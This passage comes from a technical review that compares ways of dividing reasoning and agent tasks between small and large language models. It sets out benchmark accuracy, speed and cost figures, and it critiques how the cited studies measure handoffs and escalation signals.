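| Qwen3-32B alone | 95.3 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| The pair with RelayGen | 94.8 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B alone | 86.1 | 28.3 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek 32B alone | 93.5 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| The pair with RelayGen | 91.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |

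The Qwen pair lost at most 1.7 points, and the DeepSeek pair up to 3.8. The losses are small partly because the large model still wrote 70% of the text, which also limits the speedup. In a timing test with only five problems, the Qwen pair was 1.29 times faster than its large model.

When every word on the list was used as a cue, the Qwen pair's accuracy on AIME fell to 60.0%. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of cues matters. But a longer list also has the small model write more of the text, which could lower accuracy by itself. A fairer test would hand the small model the same number of sentences, chosen at random.

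In *Tandem* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the large model writes only guidance, and the small model then does the reasoning and gives the answer. The guidance consists of the goal, a plan, relevant facts and the main steps of the calculation. The large model writes it in up to three stages, reaching a total of 100 tokens after the first, 500 after the second and 1,000 after the third.

After each stage, the small model reads the question and the guidance so far. A small classifier estimates whether the small model would now answer correctly, based on how well the small model predicted each token it read and how uncertain its predictions were. If the classifier predicts a correct answer, the large model stops. If it never does, the system uses the amount of guidance with the highest estimated chance of a correct answer, which can be none.

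With DeepSeek's 7B and 32B models, Tandem produced these results:

| | 7B alone | 32B alone | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 77.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 89.0 | 85.4 |

On MATH, the pair used 59% as much arithmetic as the large model. In a timing test on 100 problems, it took 12.6 seconds per problem, compared with 22.7 for the large model and 8.6 for the small one. The classifier contributed little to the savings, since giving every problem the full 1,000 tokens of guidance used 62% as much arithmetic as the large model and scored 83.2% on MATH.

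Tandem depends on a fairly capable small model, because that model does most of the reasoning. On counting and probability problems, full guidance from the 32B model raised the 7B model's score from 76.0% to 82.5%, slightly above the 32B model's 82.1%. The 1.5B model improved from 59.9% to 67.1%, still well below the 32B model. Fu, Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak model may not be able to fully use abstract advice.

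### Can the pair be more accurate than its large model?

Both SpecReason and Tandem report higher accuracy than the large model alone. For SpecReason, the main reason is probably the limit of 8,192 tokens. *SSR* (2025), a later scheme tested under the same limit, notes that full solutions to AIME 2024 problems often exceed 10,000 tokens. A large model that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit, even if its work so far is correct. SpecReason's small models write more briefly, so the large and small models together finish more often.

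Pan and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. On AIME, the lead for QwQ-32B paired with Zyphra's model fell from 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 4.7 points with 8,192. They also credit the explicit scoring of each step, but SpecReason showed only losses in the tests that allowed 32,000 tokens. Those tests used different large models, so they don't rule out a gain for QwQ-32B.

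*SSR* did use QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek's 1.5B model and the 8,192-token limit. In its version of SpecReason, a threshold of 7 lowered accuracy from 38.9% to 32.2% on AIME and from 87.3% to 76.0% on MATH-500. A threshold of 9 raised AIME accuracy to 47.8%, but the pair then took 19% longer than the large model alone. The reported gain is therefore unreliable even in this favourable setup.

*SSR* proposes combining step scoring with parallel attempts. The large model picks five approaches that suit the problem from a fixed list of twelve, such as modular arithmetic or a change of variables. The small model starts one attempt with each, and the large model scores every step and rewrites those below 7. The system picks the answer by majority vote. If the attempts disagree, it can rank them by average step score, counting each rewritten step as a 9.

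| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, one attempt | 38.9 | 87.3 | 63.7 |
| QwQ-32B, five attempts | 50.0 | 90.0 | 73.9 |
| QwQ-32B, five attempts with chosen approaches | 57.8 | 91.0 | 78.7 |
| SSR, five attempts | 53.3 | 88.7 | 77.5 |

SSR beats a single attempt by the large model on all three tests, by up to 14 points. But the large model does better still when it writes all five attempts itself with the same kind of instructions. The gain comes from making several attempts with different approaches, and leaving steps to the small model reduces that gain by 1 to 4 points.

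*SSR* also reports large savings in arithmetic, but it treats scoring as negligible. It estimates the arithmetic per step as C_small + R · C_large, where R is the share of steps the large model rewrites. Scoring takes little time, but the large model has to read each step to score it, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. *SSR* puts three attempts on MATH-500 at 30% of the arithmetic of one ordinary attempt. If the large model rewrites a fifth of the steps, counting this reading raises the figure to roughly 150%. In measured time, five attempts took about as long as one ordinary attempt on MATH-500 (67 seconds against 70) and twice as long on AIME.

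Tandem's gain on MATH is also doubtful, because both models scored unusually low alone. *ConfSpec* measured 92.4% for the same 32B model on MATH-500, and *Speculative Thinking* measured 92.8% for the 7B model. MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, so the two models should score about as well on the full set, but in Tandem's tests they scored 80.9% and 77.1%. Those tests had a limit of 8,192 tokens and always chose the most likely next token, while most other tests of these models drew tokens at random from the model's probabilities. The pair's 83.5% is well below what either model would score alone under the more common settings.

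Speculative decoding also reproduces the large model's mistakes. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) points out that when the small model happens to be the better one, the pair does worse than the small model alone. A looser check could in principle let a pair beat its large model by keeping the small model's better steps, but only if the checker can recognize them, and the scores on AIME suggest that this is hard. In the tests with room for full traces, no pair was clearly more accurate than its large model.

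### Is it worth giving up exact agreement?

Speculative decoding is hard to beat because in theory it doesn't lower accuracy, though *From Tokens to Steps* notes that rounding errors can lower it slightly in practice. *ConfSpec* compared the methods on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B models, averaging over five tests. Its version of speculative decoding drafts tokens by copying from earlier in the text, so it needs no small model.

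| | Accuracy (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32B alone | 82.0 | 1.00× |
| With speculative decoding | 82.0 | 1.45× |
| With SpecReason, threshold 7 | 64.8 | 1.72× |
| With SpecReason, threshold 9 | 76.5 | 0.96× |
| With Lookahead Reasoning | 81.3 | 1.39× |

Only SpecReason with the lower threshold was faster than speculative decoding, and it lost 17 points. *ConfSpec* attributes the loss to steps that read fluently but are wrong. Such steps can also slow the pair down, because the small model usually can't recover from them and the large model then rejects many of its later drafts. RelayGen was also slower than speculative decoding. In Song and colleagues' timing test, it made the large model 1.29 times faster, compared with 1.79 times for Eagle-3, a version of speculative decoding.

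The case for these methods is stronger when they are combined with speculative decoding, which can speed up the large model whenever it writes. Lookahead Reasoning raised the speedup from 1.53 to 1.82 times on AIME and from 1.39 to 2.11 times on GSM8K. RelayGen raised Eagle-3's speedup from 1.79 to 2.20 times. Both methods usually lost no more than about 2 points of accuracy, though RelayGen lost nearly 4 with the DeepSeek pair on GPQA.

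## How can a system tell which steps need the stronger model?

The methods described so far look for hard steps in different ways. SplitReason's small model marks them with a tag, Speculative Thinking and RelayGen search for cue words, and SpecReason has the large model score every draft. Other methods use the small model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gives to the tokens it writes. Others use activations, the numbers a model computes internally to predict the next token.

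| Signal | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tag | Resemblance to passages that a stronger model marked as hard | Training; then a few tokens per handoff | The small model omits or misplaces tags |
| Cue words | Hesitation, or text that is usually easy | Almost nothing | Some errors come without a cue, and good cues differ between models |
| Large model's score | How useful the large model rates a draft | Reading every draft, and rewriting rejected ones | Scores depend on the judge, which may reject sound steps |
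| Confidence | How predictable the small model finds its own text | One token, or a whole draft | The small model can be confident and wrong |
| Activations | How likely each model is to write a step with that meaning | Hours of training for each pair, then very little | Poor training labels, or no access to the activations |

A small model can also report difficulty without learning a tag. In *AgentCollab* (2026), a scheme for long tasks, the small model regularly checks its own progress and hands over to the large model when it finds none. If several checks in a row show no progress, the large model gets a longer turn. This only works if the small model can detect when it is stuck.

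*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that the large model's score is an unreliable signal of which steps need the large model. When four large models scored the same traces from 0 to 9, their averages ranged from 1.87 to 8.93. With SpecReason's threshold of 7, QwQ-32B rejected 56.8% of a small model's steps on AIME 2024 and 53.4% of the steps in traces it had written itself. Some of its own steps were surely wrong, but the small model is about a twentieth of its size, so scores that barely separate the two can't be tracking correctness closely.

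### TrigReason's three triggers

In TrigReason, the large model doesn't check every step. Zhao and colleagues compared right and wrong AIME traces from models of different sizes, identified three ways in which small models fail, and designed a trigger for each:

- **Poor initial plan.** Small models often start calculating at once or apply a familiar method that doesn't fit, where larger ones first analyse the problem. The large model therefore writes the first 20 steps of every trace.
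- **Steps that are too hard.** A small model may work correctly for hundreds of steps and then slip in one demanding calculation. If it writes a step with extreme confidence, the system discards the step and the large model writes it instead.
- **Inability to recover.** After an error, a small model often goes round in circles. If three steps in a row contain words such as "wait", "hmm" or "maybe", the large model writes the next step.

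Across four pairs of models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, TrigReason was about as accurate as SpecReason and as the large model alone. Its small model wrote 1.70 to 4.79 times as large a share of the text as SpecReason's did. The paper's abstract describes this as a ratio of steps, but the measurement counts tokens. The highest ratio partly reflects a low starting point, since SpecReason's small model must have written less than 21% of the text for that pair. The accuracy results come from tests with a limit of 8,192 tokens. With higher limits, both methods were less accurate than the large model alone.

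Checking every step is especially wasteful when the large model runs on a remote server. With the small model on a local machine and DeepSeek-V3.1 as a paid service, SpecReason, which checks every step, took 22% longer than the large model alone and cost 42% more. TrigReason took 44% less time than SpecReason and cost 73% less. Compared with the large model alone, TrigReason took about 31% less time and cost about 62% less, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 2.5 points lower.

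The triggers contribute unequally. These results are for AIME 2024:

| | Steps that triggered the large model (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 39.0 | 29.6 |
| Confidence trigger fires more often | 50.9 | 30.0 |
| Confidence trigger fires less often | 25.1 | 26.3 |
| 10 opening steps instead of 20 | 35.5 | 27.5 |
| No takeover after hesitation | 34.3 | 23.3 |

The hesitation trigger fired on less than 5% of steps but added about 6 points. The confidence trigger added far fewer points per step. Raising its frequency from the lowest setting to the standard one sent another 14% of steps to the large model and added 3.4 points, and raising it further added almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the confidence trigger with an equal number of randomly chosen steps, so some of those 3.4 points may come from using the large model more.

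### Is high confidence a good sign or a bad one?

Most methods treat confidence as a sign that the small model can handle a step. RelayGen gives the small model text that it can predict easily, which Song and colleagues measured by running the small model over the large model's traces. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) sends the next step to the large model when confidence in the current step is low. TrigReason instead treats very high confidence as a sign of overconfidence, and brings in the large model when the small model gave more than 85% of a step's tokens a probability above about 95%.

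Zhao and colleagues argue that a small model facing a step beyond its ability falls back on patterns memorized in training, which it can continue fluently and with near certainty, instead of exploring alternatives. As evidence, they report that 88 of 93 small-model traces with clear errors contained overconfident steps, while only 38.1% of all steps were overconfident. These figures aren't comparable, because the first counts traces and the second counts steps. If 38.1% of steps are overconfident, six steps chosen at random have a 94% chance of including at least one, and these traces can run to hundreds of steps, so nearly every correct trace would contain one too. It would be more useful to compare the share of wrong steps that were overconfident with the 38.1% for all steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the link between overconfidence and errors is poorly understood.

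Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GlimpRouter*, found support for the usual view, at least for the first token of a step. They measured the entropy of the small model's prediction,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. When it was low, the small and large models tended to write similar steps, and as it rose their steps diverged. In GlimpRouter, the small model therefore predicts one token of each step, and the large model writes the step if the entropy is high. The check costs a single token and never wastes a full draft.

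Averaging entropy over a whole step makes it a weaker signal of difficulty, because most tokens are predictable even in a hard step. On AIME 2025, with Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 32B model, GlimpRouter scored 51.7%. Choosing steps by average entropy scored 46.7%, slightly below the 48.3% from choosing them at random.

Both teams could be right. Uncertainty at the first token may mark a point where the reasoning could go in different directions, while high confidence throughout a step could come from routine algebra or mechanical repetition. Neither team reports how often its signal picked out steps that were wrong, so the evidence doesn't settle what high confidence within a step means.

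### Checking a draft with confidence or activations

A small model's confidence may be more reliable when it only has to answer yes or no. Like Lookahead Reasoning, *ConfSpec* compares drafted steps with the large model's own, but the small model first judges whether the two versions mean the same thing. If it gives its judgment a probability of at least 0.9, that judgment is accepted. Otherwise, the large model decides.

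Judged by the large model's verdicts, DeepSeek's 1.5B model was right 56% of the time overall and 81% of the time when it was this confident, which was in 61% of cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures are 71%, 87% and 85%, but these can't all be right, because 87% of 85% is 74%, which is more than the overall 71%. The next table shows the threshold's effect on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B models, averaged over five tests.

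| | Accuracy (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32B alone | 82.0 | 1.00× |
| Small model always judges | 60.9 | 2.17× |
| Small model judges at 0.8 or above | 72.6 | 1.83× |
| Small model judges at 0.9 or above | 81.5 | 1.68× |
| Small model judges at 0.95 or above | 81.7 | 1.56× |
| Large model always judges | 81.8 | 1.42× |

The gate raises the speedup from 1.42 to 1.68 times and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. With Qwen3 models the speedup was only 1.30 times, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding speculative decoding raised the speedups for the two pairs of models to 2.04 and 1.65 times. But accuracy falls by 9 points when the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, so the threshold would need careful tuning for a new pair of models. The gate also reduces only the work of checking, because the large model still writes its own version of the drafted steps.

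SemanticSpec, the method in *Beyond Tokens* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses activations instead of a verdict to estimate how likely each model is to write a step with a certain meaning, whatever the wording. For training data, each model wrote 20 continuations from the same point in a trace, and a language model grouped the ones that implied each other. If 12 of the 20 mean the same thing, that meaning gets a probability of 0.6. A small network called a probe learns to predict this probability from the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the step.

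In use, the small model drafts a step, the large model reads it, and a probe on each model estimates how likely that model is to write a step with the same meaning. The system keeps the draft with probability min(1, p/q), the rule from speculative decoding, where p is the estimate for the large model and q the estimate for the small one. Speculative decoding guarantees that the output follows the large model's distribution, but this method doesn't, even with perfect estimates, because after a rejection the large model writes a new step as usual instead of drawing from the corrected distribution. In the two-token example from the first section, A would come out 72% of the time instead of 60%.

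With a 1.5B model writing the drafts, SemanticSpec made DeepSeek's 32B model 2.7 times faster and QwQ-32B 2.1 times faster. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.9% and 3.9% respectively, a much larger loss than ConfSpec's. Running the probes took less than 0.4% of total time, but preparing them took about 12 hours. Probes trained on mathematics still worked fairly well on GPQA, where accuracy was 55.2% instead of 57.3%. The probes are more sensitive to bad labels. When Dong and colleagues put 30% of the training examples in the wrong groups, accuracy on AMC fell from 89.2% to 71.7%, below the 77.5% they got by replacing the probes' estimates with random numbers.

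### Does the choice of moment matter at an equal budget?

A signal can look good just because it calls the large model more often. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore compares its signal with random escalation at the same cost. This baseline is hard to beat, since random handoffs produced most of the gain in SplitReason.

SemanticSpec passes this test most clearly. The next table compares its probes with random numbers for DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B models. It shows accuracy in per cent, with the large model's share of the text in brackets.

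| | Random numbers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 (28%) | 55.3 (12%) |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 (27%) | 89.2 (15%) |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 (20%) | 91.0 (14%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.8 (31%) | 57.3 (22%) |

The probes beat random choices on all four tests while using the large model less. On AIME, the small model alone scored a little over 20%, so random choices added about 25 points and the probes about 8 more. SplitReason's learned tags beat random handoffs by a similar margin. On GPQA, accuracy with random choices was about the same as other teams measured for the small model alone, and it isn't clear why random choices helped so little.

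GlimpRouter beat random choices by only 1 to 4 points across two large models and five tests. The random runs were faster every time, so they probably used the large model less. Zeng and colleagues also report GlimpRouter's results at the threshold that worked best. Their small model left little room for improvement. On GPQA, for example, it scored 61.1% alone, while Qwen3-32B scored 61.9%.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) studies this question in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. In its system, StepGate, a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) proposes each call, and a simple classifier estimates the chance that the call will fail. The classifier uses token probabilities, checks on the call's format, agreement between repeated proposals and the riskiness of the action. If failure seems likely, a larger model (Qwen2.5-7B) chooses the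 call instead.

On 52 tasks with one call each, the small model solved 35 and the large one 48. StepGate solved 43 (82.7%) by sending 16 of the calls to the large model. Choosing calls at random solved an average of 74.7% with the same number sent to the large model, and 75.4% with slightly more. This is about what we would expect, because handing over a random 31% of the calls should close about 31% of the gap between the two models. A perfect gate could have solved at least 48 tasks by handing over 16 calls, since the small model failed on only 17. Token probabilities alone ranked a failing call as riskier than a sound one only 56.5% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the full set of signals and 50% for guessing.

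StepGate's lead over random escalation is about four tasks, which could easily be luck. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely, at 70% to 91% for StepGate and 62% to 85% for random escalation. Younesi puts more weight on a second test, with 100 tasks of about four calls each. StepGate completed 69% of them and random escalation 60%, with each sending 30% of calls to the large model. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 18.8 points, so even this result is only suggestive. If the true difference is 9 points, a test would need roughly 240 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

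*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) provides stronger evidence, although its baseline is a fixed switching point rather than a random one. Lei and Huang used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with Qwen3.5-9B as the small model and Qwen3.6-27B as the large one. The large model takes over at most once and then finishes the task. TACIT-Switch adds up warning signs, such as repeated or invalid actions and uncertainty about the next action, and switches when the total reaches the threshold for that type of task. To train it, Lei and Huang ran both models on each training task. When only the large model succeeded, a third model read the small model's attempt and marked a range of steps at which a handoff would still have helped.

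TACIT-Switch solved 159 of 274 tasks, while always switching after 16 actions solved 137 at nearly the same cost. The difference is 8.0 percentage points, with an interval from 3.3 to 12.8, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. But this comparison may overstate the benefit. The researchers tried fixed delays of only 4, 8 and 16 actions, and a delay in between might have done better. Data on uncertainty were also missing for 174 of the tasks. When Lei and Huang reran the comparison with complete data, TACIT-Switch led by only 153 to 141 and cost 8% more.

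The exact moment of the handoff mattered little when Lei and Huang forced it at different points in 75 tasks that the small model had failed and the large one could solve from the start. The large model solved 52 when it took over at the recommended step, 56 when it took over three actions earlier and 47 when it took over three actions later. TACIT-Switch could still beat a fixed switch because a fixed switch can be off by much more than three actions. TACIT-Switch usually handed over after 6 to 13 actions, so a rule that switches after 16 leaves the small model stuck for longer on many tasks. TACIT-Switch also left 20 tasks entirely to the small model. For tasks like these, a signal therefore has to show within a few actions that the small model is stuck, but it doesn't have to identify the exact step where things went wrong.

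## On long tasks, should the strong model work first or last?

In Lei and Huang's TACIT-Switch, the small model starts every task and the large one takes over if the small one seems stuck. A small model could also do simple groundwork, such as finding the relevant files, and leave the hard part to the large one. The opposite order is just as easy to build, with the large model solving the hard part and the small one testing and tidying up afterwards. On coding tasks, experiments from 2026 mostly favour having the large model go first.

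### What does the receiver inherit?

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the software runs the command, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. After dozens of steps, the agent has changed some of the project's files and built up a record of all the reasoning, commands and outputs. A model that takes over usually inherits the changed files, but the designer can choose how much of the record to pass on.

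Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, compared four ways of passing the record:

- Full record: the receiver gets everything word for word, with no notice that the model has changed.
- Sender's summary: the sender summarizes its work, and the receiver sees only the summary.
- Receiver's summary: the receiver reads the full record, summarizes it and continues from the summary alone.
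- Files only: the receiver gets the original task and a short note that a previous agent has worked on it and left its changes in the files.

The experiment used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 56 combinations for each pair included both orders, with either model going first, and seven switch points. Adding each model working alone gives 58 setups per pair, or 58,000 runs across both pairs.

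The switch points depend on how many steps the starting model takes when it works alone. By the earliest switch point, 5% of its solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty would have ended, and by the latest, half would have. If the starting model finishes before the switch, there is no handoff, so Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that reached the handoff under all four methods. They scored the single models on the same tasks.

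Their main measure is quality recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that the pair closes:

quality recovery = 100 × (R_pair − R_small) / (R_large − R_small)

where R is the percentage of tasks solved. In Claude escalation with the full record, Haiku alone solved 60.7%, the pair 69.2% and Opus alone 79.2%. The pair gained 8.5 of a possible 18.5 points, or 46%. The paper gives 47%, because it calculates the measure at each switch point and then averages. A second measure, savings retention, does the same for cost:

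savings retention = 100 × (C_large − C_pair) / (C_large − C_small)

It is 100 if the pair costs as little as the small model alone, 0 if the pair costs as much as the large model alone, and negative if the pair costs more than that.

### Escalation and downshift

These are the averages for escalation, with the cost per task in dollars. The restart row includes the cost of the small model's discarded work.

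| Escalation | Claude: solved (%) | Cost | Recovery (%) | GPT: solved (%) | Cost | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 58.7 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Large model alone | 79.2 | 0.72 | 100 | 83.7 | 0.47 | 100 |
| Full record | 69.2 | 1.61 | 47 | 67.5 | 0.36 | 36 |
| Sender's summary | 71.8 | 0.75 | 60 | 68.8 | 0.27 | 40 |
| Receiver's summary | 69.6 | 0.98 | 49 | 68.8 | 0.43 | 40 |
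| Files only | 72.4 | 0.81 | 64 | 79.7 | 0.50 | 84 |
| Restart with the large model | 79.2 | 0.90 | 100 | 83.7 | 0.51 | 100 |

For Claude, passing on the full record is a very poor choice because it costs more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and lowers the solve rate by 10 percentage points. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would cost less, at $1.12. For GPT, passing on the full record costs less than a restart, but the solve rate is 16 percentage points lower.

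In downshift, the record has the opposite effect:

| Downshift | Claude: solved (%) | Cost | Recovery (%) | GPT: solved (%) | Cost | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 54.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 63.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Large model alone | 75.8 | 0.85 | 100 | 85.8 | 0.47 | 100 |
| Full record | 65.6 | 0.51 | 50 | 81.0 | 0.41 | 79 |
| Sender's summary | 66.8 | 0.52 | 56 | 79.8 | 0.43 | 72 |
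| Receiver's summary | 63.7 | 0.53 | 42 | 80.4 | 0.42 | 75 |
| Files only | 60.9 | 0.59 | 28 | 75.4 | 0.43 | 53 |

Dropping the record raised recovery in escalation from 47% to 64% for Claude and from 36% to 84% for GPT. In downshift, it lowered recovery from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT. The 95% intervals for all four differences in tasks solved exclude zero, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the full record and the two summaries are smaller and differ between the Claude and GPT families.

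The tables also let us separate the effect of the files from that of the record. On average, both lowered the large model's score in escalation and raised the small model's score in downshift. In escalation, the files-only receiver has the small model's edits and a short note about them, which a restarted one lacks. Haiku's edits therefore seem to have lowered Opus's score by about 7 points, and Haiku's record by another 3. Luna's edits lowered Sol's score by 4 points, and Luna's record by another 12. In downshift, Opus's edits added 6 points to Haiku's score and Opus's record added another 5, while Sol's edits added 12 points to Luna's score and Sol's record added another 6.

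Escalation depends on the large model's recoverability, meaning its ability to still solve a problem it could have solved alone, once misleading text has entered its trace. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its score by only about one point. SWE-bench may also favour a restart, because large models have memorized some of its fixes and might recall them more easily from the original files than from half-edited ones.

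The same reversal appears outside coding. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models between the sessions of long shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the 4B model, it completed 23.7% of the remaining sessions when given the full record and 29.9% when given summaries. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, it completed 28.6% with the full record and 14.7% with summaries. Even with summaries, the 27B model did worse than when it had handled every session.

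### Does a handoff beat splitting tasks at random?

A pair that lands between its two members in both quality and cost may still be a bad deal. *Scrouting* (2026), a paper on choosing models for coding tasks, compares such systems with "blind mixing", in which a random share of the tasks goes to each model. If 30% of tasks go to the large model, quality recovery is 30 and savings retention is 70. The two always add up to 100, so a handoff is only worth the trouble if its own sum is higher. These are the sums for the results above:

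| | Claude escalation | GPT escalation | Claude downshift | GPT downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | −238 | 62 | 130 | 93 |
| Sender's summary | 49 | 89 | 134 | 82 |
| Receiver's summary | −33 | 50 | 115 | 88 |
| Files only | 34 | 76 | 87 | 63 |

By this standard, no form of escalation is worthwhile on average, and downshift is worthwhile only for Claude and only if the weaker model receives some of the record. For GPT, a random split would do slightly better than downshift, although Ganz and colleagues describe downshift as favourable in both families.

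The GPT result is probably due to late switches. Sol takes about 18 steps alone, and even the earliest switch came after 9 to 12 steps, depending on task difficulty, when most of the money was already spent. The sum for the full record is 101 over the three earliest switch points and 86 over the four latest. Opus takes about 35 steps alone, and on easy and medium tasks its earliest switch came after 5 to 8 steps, which left Haiku much more of the work.

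Escalation also came late. Opus took over after Haiku had done at least 25 steps, and Luna had done at least 7 of its usual 14 steps before escalation. The large model recovered less of the gap when the switch came later. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four latest. Escalating after only a few steps might work better than any switch tested in this study.

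Escalation also looked better on the hardest tasks. With Haiku's summary, the Claude pair recovered 74% of the quality gap there and kept 42% of the savings, which add up to 116. This group had only about 24 tasks per switch point, so Ganz and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

### Where does the extra cost come from?

Escalating with the full record makes the large model's steps expensive. Haiku had taken about 47 steps and spent about $0.18 before the switch. Opus then needed another 27 steps at about 5.3 cents each, compared with 2.3 cents when it works alone. Each step is a new call to the model that includes the whole record. Opus also can't use Haiku's key-value cache, so it has to process the record from scratch the first time. When Opus received Haiku's summary instead of the record, the cost fell to 2.4 cents per step and the number of steps hardly changed.

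When a task switches from the large model to the small one without the record, the price per step stays about the same, but the small model takes more steps. After the switch, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many, probably because they had to look again for information the large model had already found.

Savings also depend on how much more the strong model costs per task when each model works alone. Haiku is much cheaper than Opus per token, but it takes 80 steps where Opus takes 31, so a task costs only 1.8 times as much with Opus. Sol costs about eight times as much as Luna per task, which leaves far more room for savings.

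In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much extra work a model does when it has to rediscover what the previous model learned. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 SWE-bench tasks, for example after its first edit or first test result, and had one of three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters take over. Passing on the record or notes, rather than the files alone, reduced the median number of actions and outputs by 20–59% and the text the model had to read by 42–63%. The full record made the first prompt about twelve times longer, but the run was so much shorter that the model still read less overall. The full record also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points. None of the three receivers was clearly stronger than the sender, so these results resemble downshift more than escalation.

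In 61 of the 181 handoffs, Qwen had already fixed the bug, and the receiver only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral, the weakest receiver, ended with a working fix in 77% of these cases when it received only the files, so it broke nearly a quarter of the fixes. When it received the full record, it ended with a working fix in 95% of them.

Summaries are cheaper than records, but they can include only what the model writing them has worked out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to learn the rules of unfamiliar worlds and leave notes for their successors. For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four attempts. All six models did well with a note written by the worlds' designer, so they could use good notes. Most of the loss came from recompressing the notes at every handoff, but the notes also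 fell short because the agents writing them didn't yet understand the rules. The same problem may explain why Luna's summaries helped Sol so little.

### When should the large model come last?

SWE-bench tasks give the whole problem at the start. Ganz and colleagues also tried 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. On these, Claude escalation recovered 86% of the quality gap and kept 36% of the savings, while downshift recovered 31% and kept 53%. The two percentages add up to 122 for escalation and 84 for downshift, so escalation did clearly better. Part of its advantage comes from the test's setup, because only the model that works last sees the complete requirements.

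They also used 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. GPT escalation recovered 96% of the quality gap, probably because search results are useful whichever model found them. But the pair cost more than Sol alone, and even more than discarding Luna's search and restarting with Sol. Downshift recovered 57% of the gap and kept 77% of the savings, which sum to 134. Search is therefore an exception in that escalation recovered more quality, but downshift was still better value.

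A small model's early work can be useful even if the large model never sees it. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the small model works on a coding task for three steps, and a trained predictor uses those steps to estimate whether it will succeed. If it predicts failure, the large model restarts from the original task. Son and colleagues chose a restart partly because earlier work had found that a large model tends to repeat mistakes in reasoning it inherits. SWE-Router beat assigning tasks to the two models at random for most budgets. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) also runs the small model first and restarts with the large one, and notes that this can take longer because some tasks run twice.

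Restarting isn't always possible. If an agent has paid an invoice but hasn't sent the receipt, a model that starts again will pay twice, and one that sees the payment and stops will leave the receipt unsent. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter handoff for such cases. The system first lists what the small model has done and what remains. The large model then plans all the remaining actions, on a copy of the environment where possible. The plan runs only if it covers every remaining item and doesn't undo or repeat finished work.

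Deng and colleagues tested this on five sets of tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the small model and GPT-5.5 as the large one:

| | Average score (%) | Total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 69.6 | 108 |
| GPT-5.5 simply takes over | 58.9 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 takes over with the list and checks | 70.8 | 39 |

The plain takeover cost over three times as much as the small model alone and scored almost the same. With the list and checks, the pair matched GPT-5.5 at about a third of its cost. With the list alone, the score was 62.1%, so most of the gain came from planning the remaining work as a whole and checking it first. The version with both the list and checks had the best result in these studies for starting with a small model. It relies on tools that return clear records of what they have done, and half-finished code rarely comes with such records.

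### When is the work ready to hand over?

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders on two newer tests, DeepSWE (113 long programming tasks) and Terminal-Bench (a wider range of command-line work). The small model was Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a workstation. The model taking over got the changed files and either the full record in its prompt or a log file it could search.

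The log file worked best for escalation. It was at least as accurate as the full record in 11 of 12 comparisons, and cheaper in 11 of 12. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen on DeepSWE after 30% of Qwen's usual run, it solved 62.0% of tasks with the log file and 47.8% with the full record. Using the full record also cost 75% more. In downshift, the full record usually worked better for two of the three large models, while results for the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, were mixed.

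The next table shows the DeepSWE results with the method that suited each case. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved and the cost per task. The second model takes over after 30% or 75% of the number of steps that the starting model took when it worked alone.

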